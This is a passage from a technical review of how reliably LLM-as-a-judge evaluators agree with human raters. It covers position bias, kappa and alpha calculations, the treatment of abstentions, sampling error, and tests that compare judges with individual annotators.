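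Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of no more than 0.05 on RewardBench for this reason. When they randomised the order of the answers in each pair, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. So if every judge has a kappa of 0 on a benchmark, it makes sense to check how the test presents its items before concluding that the judges are poor.

### Stable judges with strong position bias

Randomising the order makes kappa meaningful, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring one position. To measure this bias, Norman and colleagues showed 17 of the judges each pair in both orders and calculated the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the verdict changed with the order. They also ran each judge three to five times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the runs.

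| Judge | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Alpha between runs, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 0.892 | 25.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Both are possible because repeated runs keep the answers in the same order, so a judge that always favours the first answer will favour it every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable but rarely changed its verdict when the order changed, so repeatability alone doesn't show whether answer order affects a judge's verdicts.

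On JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is correct, so a judge that changes its pick must be wrong in one of the two orders. Qwen's 36.7% flip rate therefore accounts for wrong verdicts on about 18% of presentations. Its total error rate was 35.5%, so about half of its errors came from depending on the order.

Flip rates were higher on JudgeBench for most judges. In the published table, the rate rose by at least half for ten of the 17 judges, and Llama's more than tripled. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. Answer order probably matters most when a judge finds two answers hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues saw this with GPT-4 in 2023. Its verdicts were consistent for 98.8% of pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and the similarly capable Claude-v1.

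Norman and colleagues also report a separate measure of position bias, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer. They give 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and treat anything above 0.10 as severe. These values don't fit the flip rates. Suppose that every flip favours the same position. The judge then picks that position in both orders on the pairs that flip, and in one order out of two on the rest, so

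largest possible distance from 50% = flip rate ÷ 2.

For Qwen this is about 0.095 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash about 0.061. The published values are almost exactly twice as large, probably because they are the difference between the shares of first and second picks, though ties or differences between the sets of runs could also contribute. Neither judge would reach the 0.10 threshold under the printed definition. The main finding still holds because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Qwen's verdict changed with the order for nearly one pair in five on MT-Bench and more than one in three on JudgeBench.

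A flip rate can include different kinds of change. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) separates verdicts that follow an answer's content, verdicts that stay with the same position, and cases where the judge picks a winner in only one of the two answer orders. Only verdicts that stay with the same position show a clear position preference, although any change between orders makes the verdict less dependable.

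Soumik reached a very different conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Flash. He measured a position bias of no more than 0.04 for it and the other four judges, and called the bias negligible. But that test used 50 pairs of identical answers, for which a judge can return a tie. Zheng and colleagues had found that judges returned ties for identical answers but often changed their verdicts on answers that were merely similar. Soumik's results on real MT-Bench pairs are closer to those of Norman and colleagues. When Soumik counted reversed verdicts as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties rose from 4% to 13%, so its verdict must have depended on the order for a substantial share of pairs.

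## What surveys of published validations show

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in the same way, but most published judges are validated only once, on a single task, by the researchers who use them. Surveys of these validations show how well judges match people in ordinary use, and how much the reported figures depend on choices that papers often don't state.

### Judges in healthcare

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, searched five databases for papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They screened 541 records and kept 134 studies in which a language model judged medical outputs such as diagnoses, clinical notes or counselling replies. The field is young, as only seven of the studies date from 2024 and 46 appeared in the first two months of 2026.

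The next table summarises the studies for which Li and colleagues compare the judge with human experts.

| Statistic | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Each row covers less than a tenth of the 134 studies. The median agreement of 83% and the median kappa of 0.78 come from partly different sets of studies, so the five-point gap between them doesn't measure how much correcting for chance lowers a typical judge's score. With two equally common labels, 83% agreement gives a kappa of 0.66, and a kappa of 0.78 requires 89% agreement. The studies in the kappa row may have had better judges or used more labels, since 83% agreement on four equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.77. Researchers also choose which statistic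 to publish, and those with a disappointing kappa have a reason to report only percent agreement.

Even within one row, the figures aren't directly comparable. The lowest agreement, 66%, comes from a judge that chose among four labels for links between medical terms. If the labels were equally common, its kappa would be 0.55. A judge with two equally common labels would need 77% agreement to reach the same kappa.

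The ranges also omit some poor results, including one well below the published minimum of 0.59. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had deliberately altered.

Li and colleagues don't combine the results into one estimate, because the studies differ in task, judge, instructions and human labels. They observe that well-defined tasks usually produced higher agreement than open-ended ones, and that groups of judges did well. The groups and the single judges worked on different tasks, so the groups' results are weak evidence that adding judges helps.

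### Two results from the review

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest kappa in the review, 0.59. The researchers simulated conversations in which a model explains a patient's care when the patient leaves hospital. A nurse and a physician each chose the better of two versions for 49 cases, and the researchers compared these preferences with the ratings of a DeepSeek-V3 judge.

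| Comparison | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and clinicians | 79.6% | 0.591 | 0.37 to 0.82 |
| Nurse and physician | 85.7% | 0.715 | 0.52 to 0.91 |

(The intervals come from McHugh's formula.) Li and colleagues cite the gap between 0.80 and 0.59 as an example of what happens when one label dominates. The published figures contradict this explanation. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

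chance agreement = (agreement − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa) = (0.796 − 0.591) ÷ (1 − 0.591) = 0.50,

which is what two equally common labels produce. The drop of about 20 points is the normal difference between percent agreement and kappa on balanced labels, where kappa is 2 × 0.796 − 1.

The two percentages correspond to 39 and 42 cases out of 49. A difference of three cases is too small to establish that the judge does worse than a clinician.

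Measured agreement can depend heavily on which human label is used. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, each picking a winner or calling a tie. GPT-4 Turbo matched at least one expert on 83% of pairs but the majority verdict on only about 51%.

Matching at least one of four people is easy when they disagree. All four experts gave the same verdict on just 19.2% of pairs. A random choice between the three verdicts would match them on a third of those pairs. On every other pair the experts gave at least two different verdicts, so a random choice would match one of them at least two thirds of the time. Altogether, random verdicts would match at least one expert on

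0.192 × 0.33 + 0.808 × 0.67 = 60%

of pairs or more. With more experts on the panel, the figure would rise further without any change in the judge.

Agreement with the majority is a stricter test, and by that test GPT-4 barely beat a judge that always called a tie. The published percentages imply that the experts' combined verdict was a tie for 119 of the 246 pairs, so always answering "tie" would have scored 48%. GPT-4 matched the combined verdict on 127 pairs (52%), and its kappa works out at about 0.24.

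The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their average pairwise kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five sources of text. With labels this inconsistent, the validation can't show whether GPT-4 was a poor judge or whether the summaries in each pair were too similar to rank.

### One method on 20 datasets

Differences in method make it hard to compare the studies in the healthcare review. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, avoided much of this problem by giving 11 models the same kind of test on 20 existing datasets with human labels. They used Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's rho for graded scores. These are some results for the six models that nearly always returned a usable verdict.

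| Dataset | What people judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | Best of the six models | One person and the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which answer follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | n/a |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Kappa | 0.34 | 0.55 | n/a |
| Topical Chat | Replies in a conversation | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
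| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | Quality of recipes | Rho | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The models date from 2024, so their agreement levels are weak evidence about current judges, but the differences between datasets are more informative. GPT-4o came close to human performance on QAGS and was nearly useless on Topical Chat, where people agreed with each other fairly well. The best judge also varied by dataset, and Mixtral-8x7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, had the highest kappa on CoLA. A good result on one task is therefore poor evidence that the same judge will work on another, and Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for the particular task.

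Some models refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a label. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable response with a random label. With two equally common labels, this multiplies kappa by the share of usable responses, so a judge with a kappa of 0.70 on its usable responses would score 0.56 if it failed to answer a fifth of the time. This reasonably penalises a judge for not answering, but a reader can't tell whether a low kappa comes from poor labels or missing ones.

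All six models had a kappa below 0 on DICES-990. Random labels pull kappa towards 0, so they can't explain a value as low as −0.24. Negative values across all six models suggest a systematic cause, such as a difference between how the models and the dataset define the labels, so the coding is worth checking.

All the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on model-written text. Validations on human writing may therefore overstate how well a judge will agree with people when it grades model outputs.

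On graded scores, the models also correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Narayanan found the opposite on the 1,600 summaries described earlier, where the judge's scores correlated with the experts' but barely with the crowdworkers'. Both findings can be true, because Bavaresco and colleagues compared experts on some datasets with non-experts on others, while Narayanan compared two panels on the same summaries. Between the smallest model Narayanan tested and the largest, which was 64 times the size, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the average correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. Few datasets allow this comparison, since it needs two identifiable panels that rated the same items.

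### Ties, invalid outputs and abstentions

Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on language-model judges reported agreement. They recorded the kind of verdict each judge gave and the statistics each paper used. The statistic usually suited the kind of verdict. Papers on graded scores reported correlations, and papers on pairwise verdicts reported agreement or win rates. It was much less clear how the papers handled ties, invalid outputs and abstentions, since authors rarely stated this as a choice.

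The audit covers only 24 papers and isn't meant to be comprehensive. Fourteen of the papers date from 2023 and none from 2026, so reporting may have improved since. The audit also gives little evidence that researchers often mistakenly report one binary coefficient under several names. The papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients can differ.

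These unstated choices change kappa as well as percent agreement. The table gives the counts for Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier example, in which the person and the judge each abstain on 20 of 100 answers.

| | Judge MET | Judge UNMET | Judge abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human MET | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Human UNMET | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Human abstains | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

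Dropping every answer on which either rater abstained leaves 70 answers. The raters agree on 50 of them, or 71.4%. Each rater marked 40 as MET and 30 as UNMET, so chance agreement is (40 ÷ 70)² + (30 ÷ 70)² = 0.51 and kappa is 0.42.

Counting abstentions as UNMET keeps all 100 answers. The raters now agree on 30 METs and 40 UNMETs. The 40 include ten answers that neither rater could assess and ten that one rater called UNMET while the other abstained. Agreement is 0.70, chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.39.

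With abstention as a third label, the raters agree on 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 answers. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365, and kappa is 0.37.

These calculations measure different things. The kappa of 0.42 measures how well the judge matches the person when both give a verdict. The kappa of 0.39 measures whether they accept the same answers, which matters if a developer will use only answers that the judge has marked MET. The kappa of 0.37 also measures whether the judge identifies the answers that a person can't assess.

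The values are close in this example, but they can differ widely when a judge abstains often. Suppose people mark 50 answers MET and 50 UNMET without abstaining. The judge gives correct verdicts on 20 from each group and abstains on the other 60.

| Treatment of abstentions | Answers used | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 40 | 100% | 1 |
| Counted as UNMET | 100 | 70% | 0.40 |
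| Kept as a third label | 100 | 40% | 0.25 |

All three rows are correct, and a paper could publish any of them as "the judge's kappa". Rao and Callison-Burch recommend always reporting the share of items that the calculation covers. They also warn that a result that excludes abstentions applies to the whole set only if the abstentions are unrelated to how hard the answers are, which is unlikely when a judge abstains because its confidence is low.

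With a third label, researchers must also decide whether all mismatches are equally serious. If they consider a mismatch between MET and "cannot assess" less serious than one between MET and UNMET, they can use a weighted kappa and publish the weights. Ties in pairwise comparisons raise the same problems, as the MT-Bench figures showed.

### Pooling criteria or averaging them

When a judge checks each answer against several criteria, researchers can measure agreement by pooling the verdicts across criteria or by averaging the kappas of the individual criteria. They can also combine the verdicts on each answer into one result, such as a pass if the answer meets every criterion, and measure agreement on those results.

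Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. One is easy, with 80% of answers marked MET and a kappa of 0.90. The other is hard, with 5% marked MET and a kappa of 0.20. The average is 0.55, while they put the pooled kappa near 0.85. If the judge and the person return MET equally often on each criterion, the pooled value works out at 0.89:

| | Agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
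|---|---|---|---|
| Easy criterion | 96.8% | 68% | 0.90 |
| Hard criterion | 92.4% | 90.5% | 0.20 |
| Pooled verdicts | 94.6% | 51.1% | 0.89 |

The pooled value is high mainly because pooling lowers chance agreement, so the judge gets credit for verdicts that reflect which criterion is usually met, as in the earlier example of two pooled requirements. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the high value to the easy criterion's verdicts, but both criteria contribute equally many. The pooled value would not reveal that a judge was almost useless on the hard criterion.

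A judge's results can look much worse for whole answers than for single requirements. Suppose an answer passes only if it meets ten requirements, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of met requirements as unmet. If these errors are independent, the judge will fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of the answers that should pass. A developer who filters whole answers needs this figure more than the agreement on single requirements.

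### Sampling error

A validation is usually a sample from the answers that the judge will eventually grade, so its kappa is an estimate. With 100 answers, two equally common labels and 85% agreement, kappa is 0.70. McHugh's formula gives a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ (100 × 0.5²)) = 0.071,

so the 95% interval is 0.70 ± 0.14, or 0.56 to 0.84. The interval shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

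| Answers labelled | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 200 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | ±0.07 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 |

A rare label makes the estimate of kappa less certain. If only 5 of 100 answers were violations, the judge that correctly labels 90% of violations and 90% of compliant answers would have a kappa of 0.43, with an interval of about ±0.3.

As noted earlier, McHugh's formula understates the uncertainty when one misreading can make several verdicts wrong. Suppose a judge checks 100 answers against five criteria and so gives 500 verdicts. A standard approximation for the loss of information is

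effective number of verdicts = verdicts ÷ (1 + (verdicts per answer − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between errors on the same answer. If *r* is 0.3, the 500 verdicts carry as much information as 500 ÷ 2.2 = 227 independent ones, and the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the simple formula suggests.

Researchers can avoid estimating *r* by resampling whole answers, a form of the bootstrap. They draw 100 answers at random from the 100 in the validation, putting each one back before the next draw and keeping its five verdicts together. They calculate kappa, repeat both steps several thousand times, and use the range of the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval. Drawing verdicts individually would ignore the correlation between errors on the same answer and make the interval too narrow.

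Sometimes the right unit to resample is larger than a single answer. The 1,600 summaries in Narayanan's study came from 100 news articles, so Narayanan resampled articles together with all their summaries. For coherence, the judge's correlation with the experts was 0.54 higher than its correlation with the crowdworkers (interval 0.47 to 0.60). Narayanan calculated this difference within each resample, which is also a good way to compare two judges that labelled the same answers.

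### Judges of replies to users with psychosis

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a validation that reports more than one overall figure. The researchers wrote 16 messages from imaginary users with delusions or hallucinations, based on published case descriptions, and had four models reply to each. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they developed seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people labelled all 64 replies on every criterion, which gave 448 verdicts each. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each.

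| Raters compared, all criteria | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the agreed label | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B and the agreed label | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 and the agreed label | 0.56 |
| Majority of the three judges and the agreed label | 0.74 |

The results by criterion varied far more than the overall figures. Gemini matched the agreed label on every reply when judging whether a referral to professional help was missing. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on that criterion, but only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the delusion. These judges could therefore reliably count how often a model fails to refer users to professionals, but a developer would still need people to measure how often it embellishes delusions.

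The majority vote did no better than Gemini alone. All the judges labelled the same replies here, so this is fairer evidence about voting than the differences between studies in the healthcare review. However, one weak judge out of three may have worsened the vote's results.

Comparing Gemini's 0.75 with the human figure of 0.80 favours the judge, because Gemini is compared with the agreed label, which is probably more accurate than either person's own labels. By the square-root rule, which assumes balanced labels and independent errors, a person whose kappa with another person is 0.80 would have a kappa of about 0.89 with the correct labels.

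Reese and colleagues ran each judge 25 times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of randomness in the judge's output but doesn't make up for having only 16 messages. If chance agreement was about 50%, treating the 448 verdicts as independent would give an interval of ±0.06 around Gemini's kappa. If all seven verdicts on a reply tended to be right or wrong together, the interval would approach ±0.16. The kappa of 0.34 for embellishment comes from 64 verdicts and has an interval of at least ±0.2.

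Reese and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the people who labelled the replies had clinical training. The figures therefore show how closely the judges match two non-clinicians applying criteria written by clinicians. Whether psychiatrists would give the same labels is untested.

### What a validation should report

Rao and Callison-Burch end their paper with an 11-point checklist, most of which concerns the choice of statistic and the treatment of unusual verdicts. It doesn't include a confidence interval, although they recommend one elsewhere in the paper, and it assumes that the human labels are reliable. With those gaps filled, a minimum report would contain:

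- the judge's exact model version and prompt
- who gave the human labels, how many people labelled each item, and how researchers merged their verdicts
- how many items there were and how researchers chose them
- how often the judge and the people gave ties, abstentions or invalid outputs, and what happened to those items
- the confusion matrix, for each criterion if there are several
- percent agreement and one chance-corrected statistic, calculated on the same items
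- whether each figure pools the verdicts, averages over criteria or describes whole answers
- a 95% interval, with the unit that researchers resampled
- how well people agreed with each other on the same items.

Most of this fits into a few lines. For the earlier example with 100 answers and one criterion, a paper could state that one trained annotator and the judge labelled 100 randomly chosen answers and that neither abstained. Both marked 40 answers MET and 30 UNMET. The annotator alone marked another 10 MET, and the judge alone marked another 20 MET. Agreement was 70% and Cohen's kappa was 0.40, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.58. Readers can use the four counts to see that the judge accepted 20 of the 50 violations the annotator found, and to calculate any other coefficient in use. The paper would also need to give the judge's exact model version and prompt. Measuring agreement between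 people would require a second annotator.

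## Judges compared with individual human raters

When several people label the same items as the judge, researchers can test whether the judge does as well as a person, but the comparison is fair only if both are scored in the same way. Scoring the judge against a pooled label and people against each other favours the judge. The trivia study favoured people, because the majority label they were scored against included their own votes. To avoid such mismatches, researchers have compared the judge with one person at a time, tested whether it represents a group better than a member of the group does, or left each person out of the group in turn and scored that person in the same way as the judge.

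### Distance from the average human kappa

In the second step of the test described earlier, Han and colleagues compared each of their 54 judges with one person at a time. The average Cohen's kappa between two of the three annotators was 0.801. For each judge, the researchers averaged its kappas with the three annotators and turned the result into a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between people) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between people

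A judge counted as "human-like" if its z-score was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 27 judges that passed both steps of the test, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent (Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B).

Every kappa here compares two individual raters, so pooling doesn't help the judge. The standard deviation is unreliable, though, because three people form only three pairs. If the kappas between people are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, their standard deviation is 0.08, and a judge with an average kappa of 0.73 counts as human-like. If they are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.008, which puts the same judge more than eight standard deviations below the average. A judge therefore passes more easily when some pairs of annotators agree much less than others.

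Three kappas also give little information about how much people vary in general. Even if they were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from less than two thirds of the estimate to more than seven times it. They aren't independent, because each person belongs to two of the three pairs.

The published z-scores have another problem, which a few of the judges illustrate.

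| Judge | Average kappa with the three people | Published z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 |
| Bagel 34B | 0.804 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.798 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.753 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | −2.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | −1.55 |

The annotators' labels don't depend on the judge, so a higher kappa should always give a higher z-score. Yet Llama 3.1 8B has a slightly higher kappa than GPT-4o and a much lower z-score, and Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score even though its kappa is below the human average of 0.801. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but their printed formula includes only pairs of human annotators. For the strongest judges, the published values imply a human average of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.025. With that standard deviation and the stated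 average of 0.801, about 13 judges would pass instead of 27, and none would be super-consistent.

Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may oversimplify cases on which people reasonably differ. The evidence that these judges differ from people is weak, because their kappas exceed 0.801 by only 0.003 to 0.012, and the sampling error of a kappa from 1,994 items is about 0.01. By the square-root rule, an error-free judge could reach about 0.89.

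### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people and how well the left-out person matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
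3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the left-out person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
5. Repeat this for each person, correct for the number of tests, and pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the people.

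Suppose a judge and a left-out person match the others equally well on 72 of 100 items, the person is closer on 18, and the judge is closer on 10. The person does at least as well as the judge on 90% of items, and the judge does at least as well as the person on 82%. To win, the judge's share must be significantly above the person's share minus an allowance. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 70%, but not with an allowance of 0.1, because 82% isn't significantly above 80%.

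The judge can therefore win even when the person is the better match more often. Calderon and colleagues accept this because a judge is much cheaper than a person. They recommend an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, so the allowance is largest where human labels cost the most. The result often depends on the allowance chosen. Nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset with allowances above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with allowances below 0.05.

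The experiments used six models from 2024 and ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight datasets, and models passed on a ninth when the prompt included four worked examples. These are some of GPT-4o's results with the plain prompt.

| Task | People | Allowance | Agreement between two people | GPT-4o's agreement with the majority | People GPT-4o won against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
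| Relations between words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 33% | 38% | 4 of 8 |
| Emotional support by chatbots | 4 experts | 0.2 | 69% | 63% | 3 of 4 |
| MT-Bench comparisons | 3 experts | 0.2 | 66% | 68% | 0 of 3 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 79% | 80% | 4 of 4 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 86% | 90% | 9 of 10 |

Percent agreement is a poor guide to whether a model beats individual human raters. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the majority slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other, but it didn't beat any of the experts. On emotional support, it agreed with the majority less often than two experts agreed with each other, but it passed the test. Results also varied within a task. In descriptions of skin-lesion photographs, all the models passed on colour but had trouble with shape.

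The test can fail badly when one label is rare. Suppose three people agree on all 100 answers and mark five as violations. The judge that always returns MET ties with each person on 95 answers and loses on the other five, so its share is 95% and each person's is 100%. Even the smallest recommended allowance lowers the threshold to 90%, and 95% is significantly above that, so the judge wins against all three people although it finds no violations.

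Something similar happened with ratings of summaries. Experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B's scores were similarly lopsided, and it passed the test for this quality. The other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Over all four qualities, Mistral's correlation with the experts was 0.12. Calderon and colleagues, who also offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, see some merit in Mistral's result because its scores were distributed like the experts'. But a similar distribution doesn't show that a judge can tell which summaries are inconsistent.

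Whether a judge passes also depends on who is on the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge on their measure copies the panel's majority vote. A judge that repeats the panel's mistakes therefore scores higher than one that corrects them. Careless annotators are easier to beat, so the researchers advise reporting human-human agreement and using an allowance below 0.1 when that agreement is low.

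Nagl and colleagues used this test on the law exams described earlier. GPT-5.4-mini and a judge from another company passed it on solutions written by people, but GPT-5.4-mini failed it on solutions written by models. A judge that passes on one group of answers may therefore fail on another, even when both groups address the same cases.

### Replacing one person in a panel

Crowdworkers often label only a few items each, so it is hard to compare one person with a stable group of the others. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a successor that doesn't require knowing who gave which label. For each item, they draw three human labels at random and replace one with the judge's. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel, and repeat the process on many random samples of the items.

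The judge passes if the researchers can be 95% confident that replacing a person with the judge raises disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and can rise by less than 0.04, so alpha for the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.

Because alpha corrects for chance, this test rejects the judge that always returns MET. In the example with five unanimous violations, alpha among people is 1 and the allowance is 0. Replacing one person with the judge lowers alpha to 0.48, although the judge matches every person on 95% of answers.

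Omar and colleagues ran simulations with known correct labels. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. When the researchers set the older test to pass equally few of the less accurate judges, it passed fewer of the more accurate ones.

They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of the 201 judge-dataset pairs. With each judge's best prompt, 95 pairs passed, though trying up to five prompts on the same data also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results varied greatly by task, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every judge passed, to a dataset about loneliness, where none did. On the loneliness dataset, alpha was 0.90 among people and at most 0.61 with a judge in the panel.

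One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, also has known correct labels. The average person labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is the best evidence that the test can identify judges that are as accurate as people, but it comes from a simple task with clear answers.

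The allowance grows as people agree less, so low agreement on the panel again makes the test easier to pass. In the simulations, a judge that gave random labels began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass against a large panel while matching some of its members poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with all annotators together, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators.

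### The matched human baseline

The matched human baseline that He and colleagues use, described earlier, reverses the judge's apparent advantage over people on code readability. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, which is higher than the 0.23 among the nine students but lower than the 0.40 of a held-out student. With only 124 code snippets, that 0.12 gap isn't statistically significant, so the data don't establish that the judge is either better or worse than people.

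The next table gives alpha over all items in three benchmarks. The "original judge" is the model that He and colleagues took as the best judge from an earlier study, which tested language models against the same human ratings. It is GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| Quality rated | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
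|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
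| Commit messages, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All 27 scores for the three newer models are significantly below the human baseline, and many are below the original judge's. This doesn't show that newer models are worse judges in general, because He et al. reused the prompts that had worked best for the older models, and the original researchers had picked each older judge as the best of several on the same data.

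Two methods that combine several verdicts did better in a few cases. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury merges verdicts from different judging strategies. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. CodeVisionary matched human raters on conciseness (0.53 for Java and 0.55 for Python), and both methods matched them on readability (0.52 for CodeVisionary and 0.46 for SE-Jury). Neither was reliable across tasks. CodeVisionary scored 0.02 on the fluency of Java summaries, and SE-Jury scored −0.19 on their conciseness.

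The baseline works best with at least four people. Only three people rated each code summary, so each held-out person was compared with the median of two others, and the baseline for content in Java was 0.84, only slightly above the alpha of 0.81 among people. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the judge is compared with the median of the whole panel, while a held-out person is compared with the median of one fewer rater.

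He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, for ranking judges. It measures how much closer a judge's scores are to individual ratings than random scores are, then divides that by the same figure for a typical person. Random scoring therefore gets 0 and a typical person gets 1. Items on which people agree count for more. On readability, the three newer models score between 0.85 and 0.88 and Mistral Large scores 0.82, although its alpha was higher. The intervals overlap so widely that neither statistic ranks these four judges reliably.

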